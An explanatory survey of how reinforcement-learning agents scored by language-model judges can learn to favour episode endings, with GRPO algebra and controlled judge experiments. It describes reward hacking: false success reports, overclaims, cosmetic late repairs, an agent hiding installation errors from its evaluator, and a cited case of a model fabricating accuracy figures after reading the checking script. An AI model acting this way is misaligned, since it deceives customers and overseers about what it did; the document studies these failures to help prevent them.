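# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to optimize the ending of episodes scored by language-model judges

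## How a judge's score trains an agent, and what optimizing the ending means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Since about 2024, developers have applied it to language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over many turns, calling tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a customer database and reading the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the usual length of an episode at 10 to more than 100 turns. Often the only feedback on all those turns is a single score at the end. If a task has no exact test of success, a second language model reads a record of the episode and assigns the score. If that score depends too heavily on the last few steps, training may improve the way episodes end more than it improves the work.

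### A refund request, from the first tool call to the update

For example, an online shop might use a support agent to handle refunds. A customer wants to return opened headphones that cost $120. The shop accepts opened goods within 30 days and deducts a 15% restocking fee, so the correct refund is $102. If the agent has the tools that Mohammadi (2026) gave a simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge*, it can fetch the customer's record, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and reply. That desk's written procedure requires the agent to confirm eligibility before issuing a refund, refund exactly the authorised amount, and claim in its reply only what the tool results support. Nothing enforces the procedure, so the refund tool, like a real payment system, will pay out even if nobody has checked the order's eligibility.

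The agent's *policy* is its current way of choosing actions, which training adjusts. One run on the headphones request produces a *trajectory*, the full record of the episode: the task, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results of those calls, and the *closing message* in which the agent tells the customer what it did. The policy involves chance, so a second run on the same request will usually go differently. Each trajectory the training program samples is called a *rollout*.

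In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on work of this kind at a fictional computer-parts retailer. For each task the model, GLM 4.6, produced 16 rollouts, each with its own copy of the retailer's systems. Once a rollout reached its final response, a *judge* (a language model that reads all or part of a trajectory and returns a score or verdict) compared that response with criteria experts had written for the task. The reward was the share of criteria met. The training program then updated the model's weights, and the updated model produced the next rollouts.

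Training updated the weights with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task. A rollout's *advantage* measures how far its score is above or below the group's average, and it sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages what the agent did in that rollout. Suppose one headphones rollout skips the eligibility check, refunds the full $120 and ends with a warm, well-organized message, while another does everything right but ends with two curt lines. If the judge gives them 0.9 and 0.6, and the group averages 0.75, the update makes the careless rollout's steps more likely, including the unchecked refund, and the careful rollout's steps less likely, including the eligibility check.

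*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps of an episode deserve the reward or the blame, and plain GRPO does little to solve it. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO, given a reward for success or failure at the end, distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones but not the decisions within a trajectory. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

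### Why a language model does the grading

The headphones refund has a right answer that a program could check. When an episode ends, *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, compares the database with the one correct final database and tests whether the agent's replies contained the necessary information. It gives a reward of 1 only if both checks pass. A *verified outcome* is success or failure established from the environment's state or an exact check, regardless of what the agent claims.

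Much office work has no ready-made exact check. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, give the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. The report will pass a test that only checks whether the file exists, and it may also pass a model judge that grades on overall impression. An exact check would have to recompute the rate, and someone would have to write a new check for each report. Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, trained agents to operate desktop and phone software on model-generated tasks, and considered it too costly to write checks for all of them by hand. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for its varied tasks on graphical interfaces, and uses a model judge.

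Fixed rules also make mistakes. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 trajectories of web agents and found that the benchmarks' official rules recognized only 55.9% of the real successes. One rule required the exact string "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it. A judge built on GPT-4o recognized 83.1% of the successes, but about 30% of the episodes it passed had failed, and no other judge in the comparison had a lower share. These were models of early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate current judges are. Judges can still cover tasks that rules cannot, but they pass some failures, and an agent in training can learn to produce the kind of failure that passes. Raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task is called *reward hacking*.

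### What a late-weighted score could favour

A *late-weighted judge* gives the last steps of an episode more weight in its score than their contribution to the task warrants. The incentive this creates is easy to work out, but whether judges in use are late-weighted, and whether agents trained under them change accordingly, are empirical questions.

The mildest behaviour it could favour is a polished wrap-up. The message to the headphones customer gives the order number, the date the money will arrive and a line of thanks, and every word may be true. Customers benefit from such messages, and Mehta and colleagues count better-structured replies among the real gains from their training. Polish becomes a problem when it makes up for faults elsewhere. As Mohammadi points out, a refund issued for the correct amount but without the required eligibility check produces the same reply as one issued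 properly, so an agent can perfect the reply and never learn to make the check.

A confident final report goes further, because the agent declares the task done whether or not it is. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to her card when the database holds no record of it. A failed episode with such an ending is a *false success*. Of the 1,730 failures in Advani's customer-service corpus, about 36% were false successes. Another 44% were honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not finish, handed the customer to a human, or stopped to ask whether it should proceed; the rest were ambiguous. The customer has no refund in either case. If the judge scores the assertion above the admission, though, each update moves the policy from one towards the other. (The corpus shows how often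 agents end this way, and leaves open whether training on judges' scores had anything to do with it.)

Confident reports can be wrong even in successful episodes. In one of Mohammadi's constructed cases, the agent correctly issues a refund, then says it also cancelled a subscription, although no cancellation appears in its log. An *overclaim* is a statement in the closing message that contradicts the agent's log, whether or not the task succeeded.

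In the last of the three behaviours, a late repair of appearances, the agent makes a mistake early and, near the end, changes how the episode looks without fixing the mistake. For example, it refunds $120, then reads the policy and tells the customer that her refund is $102 after the restocking fee. Or it runs the eligibility check after the payment so that the log contains one. In 75 of Mohammadi's test trajectories, the reply states the authorised amount although the refund was for the full order total. But Mohammadi's fault-injection program made those trajectories by editing correct runs. When a 14-billion-parameter model ran the same desk itself, it stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. The incentive allows this behaviour, but this small test showed no sign of it in an agent that had not trained under such a judge.

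### Apparent and real recovery

Repairing appearances is hard to discourage because real recovery also tends to come late in an episode. A judge should reward an agent that overpaid by $18 and then got the excess back, or escalated the case to someone who could, so that the shop's records showed a net refund of $102.

Marking down every episode with an early error would be a mistake. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found that 71% of successful runs hit at least one error. While recovery was still possible, 92% of the successful runs reacted to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Fabricated success, meaning a claim of results or completion with fake evidence, appeared in 26% of failed runs. Successful and failed runs can both end with the agent reporting that all is now well, and a reader can tell them apart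 only by checking the state of the files.

Real recovery also takes many more agent calls than a reassuring sentence, which takes one message. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark that starts agents from a point where something has already gone wrong, divided the agent calls used across all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of complete recoveries. The result was 21 calls per recovery for GPT-6.1-sol and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B, most of whose runs never completed. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy produces, so if a judge scores the sentence and the repair alike, a weak agent will produce many examples of the sentence to reinforce and few of the repair. This is an inference from the call counts, since the benchmark did not involve training. Most fixes in the benchmark lasted, but in one group of function-calling tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that had corrected the error later reversed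 the correction. Even an honest repair therefore needs checking both when the agent makes it and at the end of the episode.

Correcting the record without fixing the underlying error can cause further harm when work continues from that record. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) left an error in the environment and varied the history that two models received before continuing the task. The models recovered in 50.1% of cases with the unedited history, 65.8% when a truthful note beside the visible error gave the correct value, and 43.7% when the history falsely showed that the agent had already entered the correct value. The experimenters edited the histories themselves, so the result is evidence about the effects of a false repair but not about how often agents attempt one.

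### Three situations that look alike

Suppose a judge gives the same high score to two headphones rollouts, one with the eligibility check and one without. This could happen for three different reasons.

A judge may see only the ending of an episode. In the training run of Mehta and colleagues, the judge scored the final response alone, and one of Mohammadi's test judges received just the request and the reply. If two episodes share a request and a closing message, such a judge cannot tell them apart, however capable it is or however it is instructed. How much this matters depends on the task. It is hard to state the correct total for a computer build without looking up the parts, so a wrong lookup tends to show up in the answer. But if an agent skips a check before issuing a refund, its reply doesn't reveal the omission. Agents can still learn real skills from a judge that sees only the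 ending. The agent of Mehta and colleagues also improved from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), which grades the final state of the environment.

A judge may also see the whole trajectory and still base its score on the ending. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the episode. Showing such a judge more of the log may not help, since the wording of the prompt also matters. Mohammadi found that a model shown every step caught fewer faults when asked only about the reply than when asked to check each step. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) similarly found that asking whether each action helped achieve the goal separates useful actions from useless ones better than asking whether the task will succeed. Yang and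 colleagues gave their judge all the screenshots of an episode but none of the agent's own text, because the agent might falsely claim success there.

The remaining possibility is that the ending deserves its weight because it shows the outcome. "Ending" here means both the closing message and the final state of the environment, but only the state is evidence independent of the agent's word. *Anchor* (2026), which sets agents tasks in business-management software, grades the final records and ignores the trajectory, so the closing message cannot change the score. If the records show a refund of $102 to the right customer, the judge or program that relies on them is right about the result.

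Whether only the result matters depends on the task. An agent handling a refund for full-price goods can skip the eligibility check and still refund the right amount by luck, leaving the database correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such episodes corrupt successes and estimate that they make up 27% to 78% of the successes reported on *τ-bench*, depending on the model and the domain. They rely on a language-model judge to find the violations, so their estimate is subject to some of the uncertainty discussed here, but such episodes do occur. A shop that cares about the check has to score it separately. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) generally recommends separate rewards for how well the agent carried out the work and whether the user's goal was met.

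### When the reward arrives and what it depends on

A reward delivered at the end of an episode does not necessarily favour the end. *τ-bench* computes its reward after the last message, yet in the headphones case the database score is decided by the payment, which comes before the agent writes its reply. The standard update does not favour the steps nearest the reward either. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward comes at the end of the output and every token receives the same advantage. Yang and colleagues kept this rule for episodes of many steps, giving each action the advantage of its whole trajectory.

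Giving scores earlier doesn't protect against this either, because a judge could score each step by how convincing the agent's latest summary sounded.

The agent learns from the differences between rollouts that change the score. Under a database check, rollouts that overpay score lower than rollouts that refund the correct $102. Any single update also penalizes some harmless steps in the overpaying rollouts, but those steps appear in successful rollouts too, so over many groups the penalty tends to concentrate on the overpayment. Under a late-weighted judge, an overpaying rollout and a correct one get nearly the same score if their closing messages are equally good. Training then does little to discourage overpaying, and sampling more rollouts doesn't fix this because the scores barely reflect the overpayment.

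## Theory: how a late-weighted score distributes credit

A little algebra shows how strongly a late-weighted judge favours the ending, and when it lets an early mistake go unpunished. Split an episode into steps and give each step a quality between 0 and 1 for how well the agent carried it out. Give the closing message a quality *c* as well, for how well it reads. The shop in the headphones example cares about some of these qualities more than others, so the value it wants an episode to have is a weighted sum:

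*V* = *v*₁*q*₁ + *v*₂*q*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*q*ₙ + *uc*

Here *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the qualities of the steps, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the shop's weights on them, and *u* is its weight on the closing message. The judge's score is a sum of the same qualities with other weights:

*S* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ + *zc*

The judge is late-weighted if the last steps and the closing message make up a larger share of its weights than of the shop's.

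Research on learning rewards from human ratings usually assumes that a person assesses each step separately and adds up the results with equal weight, as *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) explains. People who watch an episode unfold may not do this. Psychologists have found that the most intense moments and the end dominate people's memory of an experience, which they call the peak-end rule. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) therefore calls plain summation unrealistic for ratings given after the fact. These findings concern people, and experiments would need to test whether language-model judges also give extra weight to peaks and endings.

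The weighted sum is a simplification. A confident closing message may also lead the judge to rate the early steps higher, and no fixed set of weights captures that effect.

### Four rollouts of one task

To turn scores into advantages, GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

*A* = (*S* − mean) / standard deviation

Every token in the rollout then gets that same number. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) used this rule to train agents that act over several turns, with 16 rollouts per task.

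A group of four rollouts gives a simpler example. Let *e* be the quality of all the early work and *c* the quality of the closing message, each either good (1) or bad (0). The group contains one rollout for each combination of *e* and *c*. The shop puts 80% of the weight on the early work, while the judge puts 80% on the closing message.

| Early work *e* | Closing *c* | Intended value 0.8*e* + 0.2*c* | Judge's score 0.2*e* + 0.8*c* | Advantage |
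|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.21 |

The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. The rollout with careful early work and a poor closing gets −0.73, and the one with careless work and a good closing gets +0.73. With the shop's weights, the two signs would be reversed.

Good early work occurs in two rollouts, whose advantages of −0.73 and +1.21 average +0.24. A good closing also occurs in two, and their average is +0.97. The ratio between the averages is four to one, the same as the ratio between the judge's weights. (The example is generous to the closing, since it counts a well-written message as worth something to the shop even after bad work. If the message is also false, its real value is lower.)

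Only the relative weights matter. If the judge doubled all its scores or added 0.1 to each, the advantages would stay the same. Asking a late-weighted judge to be stricter therefore changes nothing if it becomes equally strict about everything.

### Noise from the update, bias from the judge

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's rule of giving every token the same advantage follows from using a single reward at the end, no discounting and the group mean as the baseline. The rule alone may therefore not be to blame for this result. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) traces the high variance of early methods to uniform credit of this kind.

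But perfect credit assignment would remove the variance and leave the bias. Suppose the training program could work out exactly how much each part of a rollout added to the judge's score. In the four-rollout example, good early work would then get +0.24 every time and a good closing +0.97 every time, the same averages as before. The four-to-one ratio would remain because it comes from the judge.

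The scatter also makes the effect of early work harder to estimate. The average for early work is +0.24, but individual values lie 0.97 above or below that, depending on how the closing turned out. For a good closing, the average is +0.97 and the scatter is only 0.24. If rollouts are independent, the training program needs about 256 times as many to estimate the effect of early work as precisely, relative to its size, as the effect of the closing. *OPPO* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that an advantage that is constant across positions spreads the reward's variance over all of them, including positions that had nothing to do with the result.

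Finer methods of credit assignment aim to reduce this scatter. VinePPO, which Zhang's survey covers, stops at a point in the rollout, samples several continuations from there, and uses their average reward to estimate how promising that point was. But it scores the continuations with the same reward as the rollout. If that reward comes from a late-weighted judge, VinePPO only estimates more precisely the score that judge will give. *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a reward for each step from preferences between whole trajectories, which a language-model judge can supply. According to the paper's theorem, the step rewards agree with those preferences under ideal training. This guarantee is useful if the preferences are sound, but it also means that the step rewards inherit any late weighting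 in them.

Mishra and Chakraborty also argue that in tasks with rewards at several turns, GRPO's comparison with the group mean introduces a bias that grows with each turn. The term they identify is better understood as extra noise. It consists of rewards the agent has already received and the difference in value between its current situation and the start, both of which are fixed before the agent chooses its next action. They prove earlier in the paper that subtracting anything of that kind leaves the expected update unchanged, so the term gives no reason to think that GRPO favours late steps.

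### Distortions from discounting and value estimates

Discounting does favour late steps. Many reinforcement-learning methods multiply a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step between the action and the reward. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the return of step *t*:

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

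The sum runs to the end of the episode, so if the only reward is the judge's score at the end, a step taken 100 steps earlier receives that score times γ^100, which is about 0.37 when γ is 0.99. In the four-rollout example, putting 100 steps between the early work and the closing would widen the ratio from four to one to about eleven to one, unless the program normalizes the returns separately at each step. Agent episodes can be much longer. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models for agent work, describes trajectories with thousands of actions. With the same γ, the multiplier falls to about 0.00004 over 1,000 steps.

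Discounting shrinks the credit and blame for an early step equally, so on its own it slows learning about early steps but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. It can, however, affect how an episode ends. If the agent spends 20 more steps checking its work, the final reward, discounted back to the point where the checks begin, shrinks to 0.82 of its size. The checks increase the discounted reward only if they raise the judge's score by more than about 22%, and a judge that scores mainly on the closing message may give them little weight.

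Discounting would cause this distortion even with a perfect judge, but developers can avoid it. Plain GRPO doesn't discount. Wang and colleagues also turned discounting off, by setting γ to 1, when they trained with PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate how much reward will follow from each point in an episode.

Such value estimates can go wrong in a way that resembles the peak-end rule. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) built an environment with two ten-step paths. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at step 3, 6 at step 10 and nothing at the other steps. With γ at 0.95, the steady path has a discounted return of about 16.05 and the peak path about 12.81. Over 1,000 episodes, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 units to estimate these values.

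The result depended on the trace depth, λ, which controls how the learning signal spreads over the steps of an episode. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network rated the peak path above the steady one. The experimenters attribute this to plain gradient descent, which uses a fixed step size. A large reward produces a large error, and the fixed step size turns that error into a disproportionate change in weights that all the estimates share. When they switched to RMSprop, an optimizer that scales down unusually large gradients, the wrong preference disappeared.

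Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The loss in the experiment multiplies the error at each successive step by another factor of λ. When λ is 0.3, the last of the ten steps counts for about one fifty-thousandth as much as the first, so plain gradient descent would learn very little about late rewards in 1,000 episodes. A path with a big reward at step 3 would then look good because the network had not yet learned about the steady path's later rewards.

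Under either explanation, the experiment provides little evidence about judges. The environment paid exact rewards and no evaluator read an episode, so the mistake arose in the network's estimates. GRPO has no value network where this could happen, and Wang and colleagues trained their agents with Adam, which also adapts its step sizes. The experiment also doesn't isolate an effect of endings, since the largest reward on the peak path comes at step 3.

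### When an early mistake costs nothing

A late-weighted judge in the four-rollout example still takes off 0.2 for bad early work. Under some conditions even that small penalty disappears.

An early mistake doesn't affect the score if it leaves the judged part of the episode unchanged. When the judge reads only the request and the reply, an eligibility check has zero weight if skipping it changes neither. A pass/fail verdict can have the same effect even when the judge sees the whole episode. Suppose the judge in the example passes any rollout that scores at least 0.5. Both rollouts with a good closing pass and the other two fail, so the advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. The two rollouts with good early work then have an average advantage of zero, because the cut-off discards the difference that early work made to the judge's scores.

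The closing message can also make up for the mistake. If its quality can take any value between 0 and 1, an improvement of 0.25 adds 0.2 to the judge's score, which cancels the whole penalty for bad early work. Under the shop's weights, the mistake loses 0.8 and the better message gains 0.05. A message that keeps the judge from noticing the mistake scores even higher, since it avoids the penalty and still earns credit for its quality.

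Mistakes shared by every rollout in the group go uncorrected for a different reason, and this happens even with an accurate judge. If all 16 rollouts skip the eligibility check and the judge takes 0.3 off each, the group's mean also falls by 0.3 and the advantages don't change. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general derivation. It splits each rollout's contribution to the update into a part common to the group and a remainder. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the common part cancels, and only the differences between rollouts change the policy. The paper studies mathematical and other reasoning tasks with exact rewards, but the algebra doesn't depend on the task.

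Mistakes shared by every rollout in a group can be common. If the policy skips the check 95% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 will contain no rollout that runs it. This also limits what a developer can achieve by replacing a bad judge late in training. If the policy has come to end every episode with the same false assurance, a better judge will mark all the rollouts down together, and there will be no honest endings for the update to reinforce.

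If none of these conditions holds, late weighting may only delay the learning of early work. Suppose the policy in the example learns to write a good closing every time. Each rollout then scores either 0.8 or 1.0, depending only on the early work. When half the rollouts get each score, dividing by the small standard deviation stretches the advantages to −1 and +1, so GRPO reinforces good early work at full strength even though it is a minor criterion for the judge. This requires a judge that gives consistent, graded scores. If its scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average advantage of good early work drops from 1 to about 0.32. With the pass/fail verdict, every rollout now passes, so the agent learns nothing more.

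### Punishment through consequences

A reasonable objection is that the judge does not need to look at early steps, because early mistakes cause trouble later. An agent that looks up the wrong order will get confusing results and probably end with a poor message. GRPO's uniform credit helps here, because it gives the wrong lookup the same low advantage as the poor ending.

The four-rollout example made early work and closings vary independently, so it left out the effect of early work on the closing. If good early work leads to a good closing 90% of the time and bad early work does so only 30% of the time, the average gap in the judge's score between good and bad early work is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.68. With the shop's weights, the gap would be 0.92. Bad early work therefore still lowers the judge's score a lot, even though early work has a direct weight of only 0.2.

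Training can change the 30% chance that bad early work leads to a good closing. Among episodes that began badly, those with a good closing score 0.8 higher than the rest, so the update reinforces whatever produced the good closing. That may be a real repair, but if a fluent message works equally well, the policy can learn to write one after any kind of start. Once bad early work also leads to a good closing 90% of the time, the gap in expected score between good and bad early work is back to 0.2. The natural penalty for bad early work is therefore strong at the beginning of training and fades as the agent gets better at endings.

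How far the punishment for careless work fades depends on whether the agent can produce a good ending without good work. The punishment should last for a careless parts lookup, which tends to show in the quoted price, but not for a skipped eligibility check, which the reply doesn't reveal. Some consequences also come too late to affect the score, such as an accountant finding an unauthorized refund a month after the episode.

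The objection therefore holds only for some mistakes, and a developer can't tell which from the judge's prompt alone. It is strongest for tasks whose later steps use the results of earlier ones, and weakest for safeguards, such as eligibility checks, that usually make no difference to the outcome.

### Limited effort and hard tasks

So far the agent could do good work and write a good closing without sacrificing either, so the rollout with *e* and *c* both at 1 scores highest under both the shop's weights and the judge's. Late weighting does lasting harm when the agent has to divide something scarce between the two, such as turns, tokens or its own ability.

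Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this with an agent that has a fixed amount of effort. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several duties shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In the model, more effort raises each kind of quality, but with diminishing returns. For example, if quality is the square root of effort and the total effort is one unit, an agent that follows the shop's weights puts about 94% of its effort into the early work, and the episode is worth 0.82. An agent that follows the judge's weights puts about 94% into the closing, and the value drops to 0.39.

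Wang and Huang allow for an agent driven partly by the real goal and partly by the judge's score. Their distortion index divides the weight that drives the agent's behaviour by the weight the designer intended. If the judge's weights and the shop's count equally, the index is 0.625 for early work and 2.5 for the closing. The agent then splits its effort evenly between the two and achieves a value of 0.71.

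Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools. An agent must use each tool properly and also combine them properly, and the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of tools. A support desk with seven tools has 21 pairs. If an agent pays a refund before checking eligibility, the combination is wrong even though each call may be correct by itself. Wang and Huang conclude that evaluators will cover a shrinking share of what matters unless spending on evaluation grows as fast. They assume that covering each further quality has a fixed minimum cost. But a judge that reads the entire log might detect many bad combinations without anyone preparing for each one, so it is less certain that the problem grows with the number of tools than that effort shifts.

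As a task gets harder, falsely claiming success becomes more attractive relative to achieving it, because real success takes more steps and becomes less likely while the claim still takes one message. GRPO strengthens this effect by comparing rollouts within groups. If one rollout in 100 succeeds, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success. An exact check gives every rollout in such a group a zero, and Mishra and colleagues show that equal rewards produce no update. A late-weighted judge still gives these rollouts different scores because some closing messages are better than others, so on the hardest tasks the agent mostly learns how to write endings.

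In experiments on other kinds of shortcut, models generally took them more often when tasks were harder, which supports the comparison of effort. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle with access to a file system that contained the solution and a bug they could exploit. The games became harder in five stages, for instance through fewer guesses or more disks, and for most models and games the share of runs with a hack rose at every stage. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Shortcuts occurred in 2.3% of runs on chains of five small tasks and 8.1% of runs on chains of five demanding ones, although the two sets differed in more than difficulty.

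One of Thaman's cases closely resembles a false final report. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to preprocess data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. It read the script that checked submissions and inferred that the script would not load the model. It then invented plausible accuracy figures, wrote them into the report and saved an empty model file. The submission passed the visible checks, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

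These experiments varied the difficulty of the honest route without training the models. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models and varied the difficulty of the shortcut. The prompt contained a hint that gave the answer either directly or as arithmetic to work out, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. With the direct hint, the model reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps, and it took longer with each operation added to the hint. A false claim of success is analogous to the direct hint, since a language model can write one without search or calculation, but the experiment did not study closing messages.

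### Evaluators who see part of an episode

An evaluator who cannot see a step will usually guess at it, so the weighted sum is too simple in giving unseen steps zero weight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when training relies on such guesses.

Lang and Foote's group model the evaluator as a person who compares pairs of episodes. The person sees only certain observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and tends to prefer the episode with the higher expected value under that belief, more reliably when the difference is larger. The standard training procedure assumes that the person saw everything. The group prove that, when comparisons are unlimited and the state fully determines the observations, this procedure selects policies by how good their episodes look to the evaluator on average, so the episodes' actual quality matters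 only to the extent that it affects how they look.

The gap between looks and reality can go either way. An episode's *overestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent one. With these, Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to some reference policy:

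- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and looks better to the evaluator.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, but achieves less true value.

An overjustifying agent corrects a false impression, which sounds like a virtue, but it pays more for the correction than the correction is worth.

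The main theorem compares a policy that looks best with one that is truly best. If neither policy is also best by the other standard, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because a policy's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The policy that looks best has the higher apparent value and the lower true value of the two, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the truly best policy.

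The four rollouts include both kinds of error. The rollout with good early work and a poor closing is worth 0.8 and scores 0.2, so the judge underestimates it by 0.6. The judge overestimates the rollout with bad early work and a good closing by the same amount. A policy that moves from the first to the second increases its score and the overestimation error, but reduces its true value and the underestimation error. The argument about averages doesn't depend on how the evaluator arrives at a score, so it also applies to a language-model judge, provided that its scores and the true values are on a common scale.

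Lang and Foote's group illustrate the theorem with two small examples in which an agent installs software and an evaluator reads the log. In the first, the agent must install a graphics driver and then a package called CUDA, and it can run the second installation in a way that hides any error messages. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate this log too highly, and the agent learns to hide errors. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the evaluator is too suspicious when there is no message, the agent learns to print a long record that the evaluator would rather not read, so more suspicion doesn't always help. In simulations, the learned behaviour changed at the predicted level of suspicion every time in the first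 example and nearly every time in the second.

Researchers also tried giving the training procedure information about what the evaluator could see and would believe. In three of four test settings, this produced the truly best policy, which the standard procedure had missed in all four. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were compatible with more than one set of values, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have settled which was right.

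The theorem describes policies after perfect optimization, but doesn't establish how large the errors will be or whether real training gets that far. It also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know the policy. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hides its failures would discount a log that shows no failures by the right amount, so its estimates of the agent's performance would be correct on average. A judge with a fixed prompt can't easily do this, because each training update changes the agent.

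Lang and colleagues' most important assumption is that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. They exclude agents that tell the evaluator how things went, such as a system that manages someone's savings and assures the owner that the savings are growing. A closing message is this kind of assurance. The comparison of averages still holds when the judge reads such a message, but the theory does not explain how much of it the judge will believe.

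## Controlled tests of how much the ending moves a judge's verdict

To test whether judges give more weight to the ending, experimenters change only one part of a finished record and have a judge score it again. The ending has affected the score if the same fault lowers it more near the end than near the beginning, or if a new closing message changes the verdict on unchanged work. Several of these experiments use written reasoning about a medical or mathematical question instead of an agent's log. That reasoning contains no tool calls and changes nothing in the world, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

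### Moving an error from the beginning to the end

In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B reason through clinical questions step by step and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, judge the result. To test the effect of the errors' position, they added erroneous steps before or after correct chains of reasoning. The chains scored 0.540 with the errors at the start and 0.477 with them at the end.

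The difference is smaller than it looks. The judge's ratings first go into a weighted sum *S*, which can range from −1 to 1, and a steep curve then turns *S* into the final score:

*V* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10*S*))

Near the middle of its range, this curve multiplies differences by about 2.5. Scores of 0.540 and 0.477 correspond to sums of about 0.016 and −0.009, so the two kinds of chain differ by only 0.025 before the curve. (This is approximate, since the published scores summarize many chains.)

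The judge also sees the reference answer, and a tenth of the positive part of *S* depends on how well the chain's conclusion matches it. If errors at the end lowered that match by 0.25 on average, they would produce the whole difference even if the judge gave late steps no extra weight. This could easily happen, because erroneous steps placed after a correct chain tend to replace its conclusion. Zhu and colleagues suggest that evaluators may weight recent information more heavily or that a corrupted conclusion may discredit everything before it, but their test can't separate these explanations.

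They also don't report how many chains the two scores are based on, or what the same chains scored before the edits. The closest available baseline is from their analysis of length, in which chains of up to four steps scored 0.94 to 0.95. Chains of more than six steps scored far lower, down to 0.649, and both edits make chains longer, so some of the drop from 0.94 may be due to length. A missing baseline can be badly misleading. Mohammadi found that a judge shown only the request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of runs whose faults had left the reply unchanged.

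Another result from the same medical study suggests that early steps affect the score more than later ones. The experimenters compared chains that were identical except that one had an extra step. Adding a second step raised the score by 0.261 on average, but the gain fell to 0.081 at step 3 and 0.010 at step 5.

### The stated answer and the reasoning before it

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, separated errors in the reasoning from errors in the conclusion. They started with 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered copies of each:

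- The first has one wrong number, placed between 40% and 70% of the way through, and still ends with the right answer.
- The second lacks the last quarter of the reasoning, with the right answer put back at the end.
- The third has a wrong final answer after untouched reasoning.
- The fourth has the same wrong value wherever the answer appears, so that reasoning and answer agree.

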